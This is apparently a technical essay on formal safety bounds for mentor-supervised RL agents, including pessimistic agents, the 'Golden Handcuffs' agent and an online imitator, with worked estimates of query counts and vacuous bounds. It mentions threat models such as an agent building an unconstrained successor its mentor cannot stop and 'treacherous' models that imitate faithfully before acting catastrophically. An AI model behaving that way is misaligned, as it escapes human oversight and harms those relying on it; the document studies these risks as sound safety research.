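The proof splits time into $s$ interleaved sequences. With $s = 3$, the first sequence contains the predictions made at steps 0, 3, 6, the second those made at steps 1, 4, 7, and the third those made at steps 2, 5, 8, and so on. Predictions within one sequence cover stretches of time that don't overlap, so three steps count as one long step, and each sequence has the usual budget of $\ln(1/w)$. Adding up the $s$ budgets gives the bound. Ebtekar and Cohen note that any other event that never occurs in the true world can replace negative rewards.

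If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, the agent's doubt about the next step, summed over all steps, is at most about 693. The agent could therefore remain 1% doubtful for about 69,000 steps, or 19 hours at one step per second. For an event 1,000 steps ahead, the limit is about 693,000, so the agent could remain 1% doubtful for about 69 million steps, or a little over two years. These are worst cases, and an actual agent may become confident much sooner.

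The bound grows with $s$, so it doesn't limit doubt about the entire future. Confidence that no reward will ever be negative, for example, can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen credit this point to Cohen and Hutter. The preprint of that paper doesn't contain it, but the reason is easy to reconstruct.

One possible hypothesis is a world identical to the true one, except that a program runs in the background and all rewards turn negative when it finishes. The program might be searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which nobody has found. Until the program finishes, this world fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so its weight relative to the truth stays at about $2^{-k}$, up to a constant factor, where $k$ is the program's length in bits. The agent can dismiss this world only if it knows that the program will run forever,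 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine this for every program.

Suppose the agent's doubt about the entire future always stayed below some computable function that tends to zero. We could then calculate a date by which the doubt must be smaller than the amount that any program of up to 100 bits would contribute if it were still going to finish. Any such program still running on that date would run forever. The same calculation would work for every length, so we could determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. Therefore, no computable function that tends to zero can be an upper limit on the doubt.

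An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 places almost no value on what happens a million steps away, so the slow decline in its doubt about the distant future has little effect on its choices. But an operator who wants assurance that something will never go wrong can't learn when the agent will be confident of it. The problem is worse if $\beta$ is extremely close to 1, because then even worlds with a tiny weight stay in the pessimist's top set as the dates of their changes approach.

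The slow decline also seems to conflict with a step in Ebtekar and Cohen's regret proof. At each step, they measure how much the agent's predictions about the entire future differ from the truth, then sum the squares of these differences. They state that the expected sum is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Suppose the truth has weight $w = 1/2$, and the other half is spread over worlds that change at later and later steps, so that all changes after step $t$ have a total weight of $1/(2\ln t)$. The difference at step $t$ is then $1/(1+\ln t)$. The squares add up to more than 5,000 in the first million steps, while $\ln(1/w)$ is 0.69.

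Comparing predictions only over the agent's effective horizon appears to repair the step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a million steps, this makes one term of the regret bound about a hundred times larger. The extra factor grows only like $\ln T$, so the claimed overall rate still seems to hold.

### How the prior can stop the agent learning

A program's length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the language changes the length of a world's shortest description by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. If the translator takes 500 bits, a true world that takes 1,000 bits to describe in one language takes at most 1,500 in the other, and the error budget rises from 693 nats to at most 1,040, a modest increase for prediction.

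The choice can matter much more for an agent that has to act. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent that simply maximises expected reward may never become optimal, even in the limit, if it believes that exploring would lose it too much reward.

In the earlier choice between a known 0.6 and an untried action that would always give 0.9, suppose the agent also considers a bad world, where taking the second action even once means zero reward forever. If the bad world has more than a third of the weight, the second action's expected value is below 0.6. The agent then never tries it, because, as before, it learns nothing about the second action by repeating the first. A designer could cause this by accident, by choosing a language in which the bad world has a short description.

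A mentor who takes the second action would show the agent its mistake, but a bad prior also delays the agent's query to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent can query here only if it draws the good world, and then it queries only 15% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the good world has weight $2^{-k}$ and the agent knows that its mentor always takes the second action, the agent waits $2^k/0.15$ steps on average for its first query.

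| Prior weight of the good world | Error budget | Average wait for the first query |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 6.9 nats | about 6,800 steps |
| $2^{-20}$ | 13.9 nats | about 7 million steps |
| $2^{-50}$ | 34.7 nats | about $7.5 \times 10^{15}$ steps |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 693 nats | about $7 \times 10^{301}$ steps |

At one step per second, the delay in the third row is about 240 million years. During that time the agent predicts perfectly and almost never queries, so its operator might easily conclude that it has finished learning. The limit theorem still holds in every row, because the query eventually comes. The delay is this long because the bad world's predictions match the true world's for everything the agent does on its own. A low prior weight does not always have this effect.

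Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the usual replies to two objections to universal priors are in tension. The first objection is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data come in. The second is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that a computable approximation can be used instead. But computable approximations do not always converge, so someone who builds one can't assume that data will eventually correct a poor choice of machine.

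### Does pretraining make the truth more likely?

In practice, nobody would deploy an agent with no prior data. The truth's weight after pretraining becomes its starting weight for deployment, just as it does after a mentor-led start. If that weight is 99%, the limit on the remaining error is only 0.01 nats, and the limit on summed doubt about an event 1,000 steps ahead falls from 693,000 to about 10. This needn't take much data. At the earlier rate of one doubling of the odds per observation, 1,000 observations would raise a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$ to about 50%.

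This is a good reply when the agent can use the data to distinguish the worlds, but in the lever example it can't do so with any number of pulls before step one billion. Pretraining could help, for example if the data include a note from the engineers that the levers will swap, but someone has to know about the change and write it down.

The other hope is that neural networks are already biased towards simple explanations, so that a simple true hypothesis starts with a reasonable weight. Ebtekar and Cohen cite three papers from 2024 and 2025 for this, including *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025). They write that deep networks may succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction well. If so, they think it may be feasible to adapt existing machine learning methods to build their agent.

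This gives the reply some support, but Ebtekar and Cohen don't estimate $w(\mu)$ for any trained network. A preference for simple explanations also helps only to the extent that the truth is simple, and the shortest accurate description of a hospital may be very long. Neth's argument applies here too, since a network that resembles a universal predictor on its training data may not share its convergence guarantee. An operator therefore can't yet rely on the 0.01-nat budget.

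### What if the truth is not on the list?

If the agent gives the true world no weight, $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the agent's errors. This is a practical worry because Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models, and simple classes are the most likely to leave out the true world.

Something weaker survives if the list contains a good approximation. Suppose some model on it has a prior weight of $w$ and differs from the truth by $\delta$ nats per step on average. The same derivation as before then gives

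$$\text{total expected error up to } T \ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w} + \delta\,T.$$

With a budget of 693 nats and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term overtakes the first after about 69,000 steps and reaches 10,000 nats after a million. Averaged over all steps, the first term shrinks as the agent keeps running, but the second stays at 0.01 nats per step.

Both of the pessimistic agent's performance guarantees can also fail. Suppose the agent knows an action that gives a reward of 0.4. Its mentor always takes a second action, which gives 1 or almost 0 with equal probability, so the mentor averages about 0.5. But the agent has only two models of the second action, one with a 25% chance of a reward of 1 and the other with a 75% chance. It starts with equal weights on both, and $\beta$ is 0.95.

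Each success triples the odds in favour of the 75% model, and each failure divides them by three. Successes and failures are equally common, so the odds never converge. When the odds are even, the agent takes its known action, because the second action has a worst case of 0.25, and it queries the mentor with probability 8.75%. Once failures outnumber successes by ten, the agent assigns almost no probability to the 75% model and queries only about once in 340,000 steps, while still earning 0.4 instead of 0.5.

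The odds always return to even eventually, by chance, and each time the query probability returns to 8.75%. So the query probability doesn't tend to zero, and the agent keeps falling 0.1 short of its mentor, however long it runs. If the list had also included a model with a 50% success rate, at any positive weight, the agent would eventually settle on that model and take the second action by itself.

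## What does a bound with explicit rates promise after a million steps?

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimist, Ebtekar and Cohen's "Golden Handcuffs" agent has a performance bound that holds at every time $T$ with explicit constants. The bound applies in similarly general worlds. It grows more slowly than $T$ at a known rate, so it rules out the unlimited delays that a theorem about the limit allows. But its constants are so large that, in the two settings worked out below, the bound is vacuous for at least the first 70 trillion steps.

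### A loss that the agent only imagines

The agent is cautious because, like an employee in golden handcuffs, it earns too much to risk losing it. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as $-L$, where the designer chooses $L$. The agent maximises expected reward over all its hypotheses, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent looks for the worst case in a top set of hypotheses whose size depends on $\beta$.

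Suppose the agent earns a steady 0.8 and considers a new scheme. It assigns 95% probability to the scheme giving 1 forever, and 5% to it giving $-L$ forever. The scheme's expected value is

$$0.95 - 0.05\,L.$$

With $L = 1$ this is 0.90, so the agent tries the scheme. With $L = 10$ it is 0.45, and the agent keeps what it has. An agent that earned only 0.3 would still try the scheme at $L = 10$, because 0.45 is more than it already earns.

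The mentor takes over for safety when even the best policy has an expected value of −1 or less. The true value is never below 0, so an estimate this low means the agent is seriously unsure what comes next. If the only bad outcome it considers possible is that all further rewards will be $-L$, it hands control to the mentor when the probability of this reaches 10% to 18% with $L = 10$, or 1% to 2% with $L = 100$, depending on how much reward it expects otherwise.

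The mentor also takes over for exploration. At each step $t$ on which the agent is free to act, it starts a mentor rollout with probability $\eta(t)$. It picks a mentor at random, and that mentor keeps control for $H(t)$ steps:

$$\eta(t) = t^{-1/3}, \qquad H(t) = \frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}.$$

A rollout has to be long because a single action may reveal little about a plan whose rewards come later. At step one million with $\gamma = 0.99$, a rollout lasts about 230 steps, which account for about 90% of the weight in the value formula.

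### How often is the mentor in control?

The figures from here on come from putting numbers into Ebtekar and Cohen's formulas, and are not their own. At step one million, the probability of starting a rollout is 1%, so the agent acts freely for about 100 steps between rollouts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the mentor then acts for 230 steps. The mentor's share is therefore

$$\frac{230}{100 + 230} \approx 70\%.$$

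Over the first million steps, the query rate is about 74%, or 740,000 queries. A bare $t^{-1/3}$ schedule with one-step queries would need only 15,000.

| Step | Mentor's share, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Mentor's share, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| one thousand | 54% | 92% |
| one million | 19% | 70% |
| one billion | 3.3% | 26% |
| one trillion | 0.5% | 4.4% |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the share falls to 10% near step $5 \times 10^{10}$ and to 1% near step $1.6 \times 10^{14}$. At one step per second, that takes about 1,600 years and 5 million years respectively. With a shorter horizon, $\gamma = 0.9$, the share reaches 10% much sooner, after about 15 million steps, or roughly six months.

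These shares are close to what an operator would see, because the schedule depends only on the step number. An agent that had learned everything about its world by step 1,000 would still hand over 70% of its steps to its mentor around step one million. Safety deferrals would add to that share.

### Five terms and a million steps

Theorem 1 limits the agent's shortfall against its best mentor. Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's at step $t$, or zero if the agent is ahead. The comparison includes every mentor that a rollout picks with probability at least $\rho$, so $\rho = 1$ if there is only one mentor. Write $G$ for the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $B$ for its error budget, $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the truth. If true rewards are never negative, then

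$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^2\right] \ \le\ \ & \tfrac{1}{4}\,G\,T^{2/3}\ln T \;+\; 12\,G^2 (L+1)^2\,T^{1/3} \;+\; 8\,G^3 B\,L\,(L+1)^2 \\
& +\; 4B\left(\frac{L+2}{\rho}\right)^2 T^{2/3} \;+\; 6\,(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}.
\end{aligned}
$$

No gap can exceed 1, so the left-hand side is at most $T$ for any agent. The bound is therefore vacuous until the right-hand side falls below $T$.

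Take one mentor, $L = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, which is a generous weight for a realistic world. Then $B$ is about 69.3. After a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, and the fourth term is

$$4 \times 12^2 \times 10{,}000 \times 69.3 \approx 399\ \text{million}.$$

The table lists all five terms in the order of the formula, for this setting and for a more demanding one with $L = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-1000}$.

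| Source of the loss | $L=10$, $\gamma=0.9$, $w=2^{-100}$ | $L=100$, $\gamma=0.99$, $w=2^{-1000}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside a rollout | 0.35 million | 3.5 million |
| Plans that a rollout interrupts | 14.5 million | 120 billion |
| Plans that a safety deferral interrupts | 671 million | $5.7 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Wrong predictions of what the agent and its mentors would earn | 399 million | 290 billion |
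| Rewards that arrive after a rollout ends | 7.3 million | 610 million |
| **Total** | **1.09 billion** | **$5.7 \times 10^{15}$** |

Since the sum can't exceed one million anyway, the bound in the easier setting is about 1,100 times too large to be informative.

The third term doesn't grow with $T$, so the fourth eventually dominates. To find roughly when the bound stops being vacuous, set the fourth term equal to $T$ and divide by $T^{2/3}$:

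$$T^{1/3} \approx 4(L+2)^2 \ln\frac{1}{w} \approx 39{,}900.$$

The other terms raise this to about 40,700, and cubing it gives $T \approx 7 \times 10^{13}$, which is about 2 million years at one step per second. In the demanding setting, the same calculation gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ steps, which would take more than 700 million years even at a million steps per second.

Even then, the bound only begins to rule out the worst possible performance. If an operator wants the typical gap to be at most 0.1, the average squared gap must be at most 0.01. The bound divided by $T$ shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$, so making it a hundred times smaller takes a million times as many steps, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$ in the easier setting.

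The theorem also implies a bound on ordinary regret. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the gaps is at most the square root of the product of $T$ and the sum of their squares, so regret grows no faster than about $T^{5/6}$, which is barely sublinear. Ebtekar and Cohen also bound the number of steps at which the agent is behind by more than a fixed tolerance, and this bound grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

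These dates all follow from the theorem as stated. The doubtful step in its proof, discussed above, affects the fourth term. Repairing it by comparing predictions over a limited horizon would multiply that term by roughly half the rollout length, moving the first date from $7 \times 10^{13}$ to about $3 \times 10^{18}$ and the second to about $5 \times 10^{30}$.

Some inputs matter much more than others. In the easier setting, changing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 barely changes when the bound stops being vacuous. Using ten equally likely mentors instead of one reduces $\rho$ to 0.1 and makes this take about a million times as long. Better prior knowledge helps most. If pretraining raised the weight of the truth to one half, the bound would stop being vacuous after about 2 billion steps, or 69 years at one step per second.

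### How many deferrals does safety cost?

Theorem 3 gives a much better result for the safety deferrals alone. For any number of steps $s$, it limits the probabilities that the agent itself assigns to its value being −1 or less $s$ steps later. Summed over the agent's whole life, they come to at most

$$L\left(s + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

in expectation. With $s = 0$, this is a limit on the expected number of safety deferrals:

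$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

Each deferral uses up some of the agent's limited doubt. An expected value of −1 is possible only if the agent's doubts about future rewards, averaged with the discount weights, are at least $1/L$. By Lemma 2, its doubts about the reward $s$ steps ahead add up to at most $s\ln(1/w)\,$ over its whole life. Averaging these limits with the same weights caps the total at $\ln(1/w)/(1-\gamma)$. If each deferral uses at least $1/L$, there can be at most $L\ln(1/w)/(1-\gamma)$ deferrals.

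In the easier setting, the limit is about 6,900 deferrals, which take less than two hours at one step per second. Scheduled rollouts use more than 100 billion steps before the value bound stops being vacuous. The demanding setting allows 6.9 million safety deferrals, or about 80 days at the same rate, so its limit is vacuous for a deployment of a million steps. Theorem 3 doesn't depend on the doubtful step in the proof of Theorem 1.

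The limit doesn't say when the deferrals happen. Some may come very late, for the same reasons that prediction errors can.

### Each extra bit of safety

The safety guarantee depends on a short calculation. Let $m$ be the probability that the agent gives to all rewards from now on being $-L$, which is at least a fixed multiple of the stopping probability. Even the best policy then has an expected value of at most

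$$(1-m)\cdot 1 - m\,L = 1 - (L+1)\,m.$$

This is at most −1 if $m$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. A larger $L$ therefore makes the agent defer at moments when the stopping probability is smaller, and picking out those moments generally takes a longer program.

Corollary 6 turns this into a statement about events. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

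$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent never causes $E$ on its own until a mentor has done so. The constant $C$ is the same for every event, but Ebtekar and Cohen don't give its value. It depends on the programming language behind the prior.

The corollary also covers repetitions. The agent can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

$$n \log^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If $L$ is ten bits larger than necessary, so that the right-hand side is 1,024, the agent can't cause $E$ on its own until $E$ has happened about 37 times. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, by contrast, ends the first time $E$ happens.

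An $L$ of 10 or 100 is far too small for this. Even if $C$ were zero, $L = 10$ would cover only events that take up to 3 bits to describe, and $L = 100$ would cover only events that take up to 6 bits, while one character of ordinary text takes 8.

Each further bit in $K(E)$ doubles the $L$ that the corollary requires. The fourth term of Theorem 1 grows as $L^2$, and the date at which the bound stops being vacuous grows as the cube of that term's coefficient. Once $L$ is large, the date is therefore roughly proportional to

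$$\left(L^2\right)^3 = L^6,$$

so every extra bit multiplies it by $2^6 = 64$. Ten extra bits multiply it by about $10^{18}$. With the other values from the easier setting and $C$ still at zero, covering events of up to 20 bits takes an $L$ of about a million, and the value bound is then vacuous until about $3 \times 10^{43}$ steps.

The agent's actual delay need not grow this fast. The rollout schedule doesn't contain $L$, and the limit on safety deferrals only doubles with each bit. But Corollary 6 gives a minimum delay if we use the arrival of step $N$ as the event. If $L$ is large enough to cover every event of up to 30 bits, the mentor has to choose the action at every step up to about 2.4 million, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent. For events of up to 40 bits, this rises to about 1.2 billion steps, or 38 years at one step per second.

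This minimum nearly doubles with each bit, so even tighter proofs would leave a long wait. With any $L$ that secures the guarantee under the universal prior, the operator must accept a long period of mentor control. As with the earlier agent, a designer could shorten this period only by narrowing the hypothesis class.

The corollary also doesn't cover every danger. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then takes over may be unable to stop that successor.

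### How loose is the bound?

Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on the shortfall, so the agent may do far better than $7 \times 10^{13}$ steps suggests. With $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is vacuous over the first million steps even for an agent that knows its world from the start. For that agent $w = 1$, so $B$ is zero and the two terms that contain it vanish, but the remaining three add up to about 22 million.

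A direct calculation gives a much smaller number. Such an agent has nothing to fear and acts optimally, except that a rollout may interrupt its plans. An interruption $s$ steps ahead costs at most $\gamma^s$, and the chance of one starting at any given step is at most $\eta(t)$. The gap at step $t$ is therefore at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{\infty}\gamma^s\,\eta(t) = \frac{\eta(t)}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 0.1 at step one million. The squared gaps add up to at most about 28,000 over the first million steps, roughly 800 times less than the theorem allows. This doesn't tell us how loose the bound is for an agent that still has to learn, but it would be a mistake to read the dates as forecasts.

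Other schedules are possible. If rollouts started with probability $t^{-a}$, the number of mentor-led steps would grow roughly as $T^{1-a}$ and the fourth term as $T^{2a}$. The two rates are equal at $a = 1/3$, which gives the best overall rate obtainable from this proof. An operator with a fixed deadline might prefer a different balance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, starting rollouts a hundred times less often would cut the mentor's share at step one million from 70% to about 2%. But the fourth term has $\eta(T)^2$ in its denominator, so it would become 10,000 times larger, and the bound would stay vacuous for about a trillion times as long. The agent's actual performance might hardly get worse, if a few rollouts were enough to show it what the mentor can do.

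Only experiments can settle this. Ebtekar and Cohen write that "experimental validation will be needed" to see whether the balance between performance and safety can suit real tasks. They also want theory to predict whether a good experimental result would carry over to other situations. Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its universal prior is uncomputable. A version limited to events that a program can recognise quickly would be computable, but still very slow.

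The nearest evidence comes from a different method. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tests SOOPER, a safe-exploration agent that starts from an existing policy and has an adjustable degree of pessimism. In a simulated task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, more pessimism made the agent satisfy its safety constraints consistently, without much loss of performance. On a real race car, SOOPER improved on its starting policy and kept within the constraint while it learned. These results make it plausible that an agent can be moderately pessimistic without losing much performance. They don't show how much performance it would lose with an $L$ of a million, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes the trade-off between pessimism and exploration as inherent.

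Work on practical versions is at an early stage. Ebtekar is the founding research scientist of AIXI Labs, a London non-profit with a core team of three, including Hutter. The lab studies variants of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and aims to apply the most promising safety ideas to agents based on large language models.

### The costs that never fade

Scheduled rollouts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, the number of safety deferrals is finite, and the average shortfall against the best mentor tends to zero. An operator who could wait long enough could ignore all three, but would still have to keep a mentor on call because the rollouts never stop entirely.

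The loss of useful novelties, by contrast, is permanent. Corollary 6 applies to every event with a short enough description, whether it is a disaster or a breakthrough. If no mentor ever causes the event, the agent won't either, however long it runs. This rules out some harmless actions and some results beyond the mentors' skill.

This can stop the agent from doing familiar things better. Recall the mentor who flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. This mentor averages 0.75, and will practically never average more than 0.95 over a thousand steps. An agent that always took the better action would soon do so, but a short program can recognise the first time this happens. If $L$ is large enough to cover that event, reaching it puts the agent in a situation with an expected value of −1 or less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that is certain to set the record is worth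 at most

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8.$$

The agent prefers to take the worse action occasionally to stay below the record, unless a mentor's rollout happens to take it above the record. Theorem 1 allows this because it guarantees only that the agent will eventually perform as well as its best mentor.

Raising $L$ to cover more complicated disasters makes the problem worse. It blocks more complicated novelties and holds back simple ones for longer. If a useful event takes ten bits fewer to describe than the disasters the designer has in mind, the agent may have to wait until the event has happened about 37 times before causing it on its own. In the extreme case, the event is "an action that no mentor would ever take here", and the agent never takes such an action if the mentors are short programs and $L$ is large enough.

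Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more capable or adventurous mentors may help, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. This is demanding because a mentor has to act safely from any situation the agent or another mentor has left behind. If an adventurous mentor does cause a disaster, the corollary no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it, unless $L$ was large enough to cover repetitions too.

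## How many questions does an imitation learner ask, by its bound and in experiments?

An agent that only has to copy its mentor needs to know when it can predict the mentor well enough to act alone, but it doesn't need to estimate rewards or compare plans. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes such an agent, the imitator, and proves an explicit limit on how much it queries. The paper also tests the imitator on a small problem, so we can compare the limit with an actual number of queries.

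The theorems allow worlds as general as those of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. The imitator can't outperform its mentor, but it is useful because it frees the mentor's time.

### How the imitator decides

The imitator has a list of mentor-models with a weight for each, and it updates the weights only when it queries. Before each step it ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and everything ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. When the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the probability left over. If $\Pi_t^\alpha$ is the set of kept models, the query probability is

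$$\theta_t = 1 - \sum_{a}\ \min_{\pi \in \Pi_t^\alpha} \pi(a \mid h_{<t}).$$

Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and two models with equal weight. The mentor goes left 80% of the time in the true model and 50% of the time in the other. The lowest probability across the two models is 50% for left and 20% for right. So the imitator goes left on its own 50% of the time, goes right on its own 20% of the time, and queries the mentor on the remaining 30% of steps.

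Each query adds about 0.19 nats of evidence for the true model on average. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the imitator drops the wrong model once the odds against it reach about 1,000 to 1. This takes about 36 queries, spread over about 120 steps. The imitator never queries again after that, because only one model is left and there can be no disagreement between models.

If the mentor never takes some action, the true model gives that action probability zero, and the imitator won't take it on its own as long as it keeps the true model. By Theorem 2, the imitator keeps the true model forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. This bound is 99.8% in the example.

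This means that $\alpha$ must be well below $w$. A commenter on Cohen's 2021 post announcing the imitator, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, worked out what happens otherwise. With ten billion equally weighted models and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If all 10,000 predict the same disastrous action, the imitator takes it without querying the mentor.

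### What the bound allows

Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over the imitator's whole life. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions to choose from,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \ \le\ \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Call the right-hand side $Q$. An operator wants to know the number of queries, which is the sum of the probabilities themselves. Hölder's inequality connects the two:

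$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t \ \le\ \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t^3\right)^{1/3}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}1\right)^{2/3}.$$

The expected number of queries in $T$ steps is therefore at most $Q^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

This bound is less than $T$ only when $T$ is greater than $Q$. The theorem allows the imitator to query at every step up to step $Q$, since querying with probability 1 on $Q$ steps makes the sum of the cubed query probabilities exactly $Q$. After that, the average query rate over the first $T$ steps is at most $(Q/T)^{1/3}$. The rate is guaranteed to be below 10% only after $1{,}000\,Q$ steps, and below 1% only after $1{,}000{,}000\,Q$ steps.

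For the two-model example, $Q$ is

$$2 \times 10^9 \times 60 = 1.2 \times 10^{11},$$

or about 3,800 years at one step per second. The actual cube-sum is about 3.

Because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound in practice grows as $1/w^4$, so each extra bit in the description of the true model multiplies the bound by 16. With two actions and $\alpha$ set to a hundredth of $w$, $Q$ is about a billion steps if $w$ is one half, or 30 years at one step per second. If $w$ is $2^{-100}$, $Q$ is about $10^{128}$ steps. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness of their approach. They found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

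The safety theorem, Theorem 5, has the same problem. It guarantees that an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it would have been sufficiently unlikely with the mentor in control throughout, assuming that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. In the two-model example with 1,000 steps, its upper bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls below 1 only if the mentor would cause the event with a probability below about $10^{-214{,}000}$.

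### The travel agency

In the experiment, the mentor works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the mentor sends the restaurant team four yes-or-no instructions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each instruction, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ mentor-models.

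One client makes a request on a quarter of the steps, and the other two each make one on a sixteenth. On the remaining 62.5% of steps, no client makes a request, and every model predicts that the mentor does nothing. A client quits if some other set of probabilities makes the instructions so far more than 100 times as likely as the client's own set does.

Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$. On the first request, the imitator queries with probability 80/81, because almost every set of instructions is impossible under some model. It was still cautious at step 1,000 of one run. The mentor sends one set of instructions for the second client 22% of the time, but the imitator would send those instructions unaided only 11% of the time, because that was their probability under one of the models it was still considering.

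Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever quit. That is 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps on which somebody made a request. The second figure is fairer because no agent would need help with the other steps.

With 17 possible actions and equal starting weights, $Q$ for this problem is about $2.2 \times 10^{50}$, which includes a factor of $1/\alpha^3 = 10^{42}$. For a run of 32,768 steps, the bound allows about $6 \times 10^{19}$ queries. A larger $\alpha$ wouldn't make the bound useful, because $Q$ is still about $3 \times 10^{31}$ at the largest $\alpha$ for which Theorem 2 guarantees keeping the truth with 99% probability.

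| Problem | Steps before the bound rules anything out | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ | about 36 (calculated) |
| Two models, $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{44}$ | about 170 (calculated) |
| Travel agency, $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{50}$ | 487 (measured) |

### Why so few questions were enough

We can predict the measured number fairly well without the theorem. For each client, the imitator takes longest to learn whether one of the probabilities is 1/3 or 2/3. Each query about that client doubles the odds in favour of the right value two times out of three and halves them otherwise, so a net doubling takes three queries on average. Reducing the probability of the wrong value below $10^{-14}$ takes about 47 doublings, or about 140 queries per client and 420 for all three. The measured number is probably a little higher because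 the imitator has to wait for the slowest of the four probabilities for each client.

In this calculation, $\alpha$ affects only the number of doublings. Lowering $\alpha$ to $10^{-28}$ would roughly double the number of queries but increase the bound by a factor of $10^{42}$.

The half-million models differ only in their answers to 12 small questions, and each query gives evidence on four of them. The same three situations recur, and every wrong model soon makes predictions that differ from the true model's. Once the imitator has dropped all the wrong models, its weights stop changing and it makes no more queries.

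Adding 12,300 models to the list, which makes it only 2.3% longer, would raise the number of queries from 487 to about 12,300, one for every request. Each new model copies the mentor perfectly except that it ignores one request, a different one for each model. It fits all the evidence until that request arrives, so the imitator has still kept it at that point. No action is then possible under every kept model, so the imitator is certain to query.

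A list of all computable mentors contains these models, though no designer would add them on purpose. A model's weight falls as its exception takes more bits to describe. With the earlier code for whole numbers and nearly all the weight on the true model, $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ keeps such exceptions on the list for roughly the first 70 billion requests.

### Logarithmic or linear?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He imagined $N$ models of a mentor, one of them right, and $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one of these decisions, which the agent can't identify in advance, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, the output of a single wrong model differs from that of all the other models.

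Every decision looks the same to the agent, because $N-1$ models agree and one disagrees. The model that disagrees is usually wrong, but in one decision it is the only model that is right. The agent therefore has to query every time, at least until that dangerous decision has passed. With a thousand equally likely models, that can take a thousand queries. Ten would have been enough if each query had ruled out half of the remaining models.

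The number of queries thus grows with $1/w$ in the bad case and with $\log(1/w)$ in the good one. Section 3's error budget is logarithmic because it applies to an agent that averages over all its models. An agent that has to respect each plausible model separately has no such protection. Christiano thought that the true model's prior weight was probably below

$$2^{-10^{14}},$$

which makes linear growth hopeless. Cohen agreed that the growth could be no better than linear in this case and said that the bound he had proved was worse.

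However, he found the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. He argued that if the agent first sees a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. The number of queries should then grow logarithmically for a long time. Eventually, the remaining models might be ones that could predict the mentor perfectly but give a harmful prediction at some chosen moment. Christiano and Cohen call these models treacherous because they have in mind hypotheses that are themselves programs with goals. From then on, the number of queries would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' prior weight to that of the truth, which could be far smaller than $1/w$.

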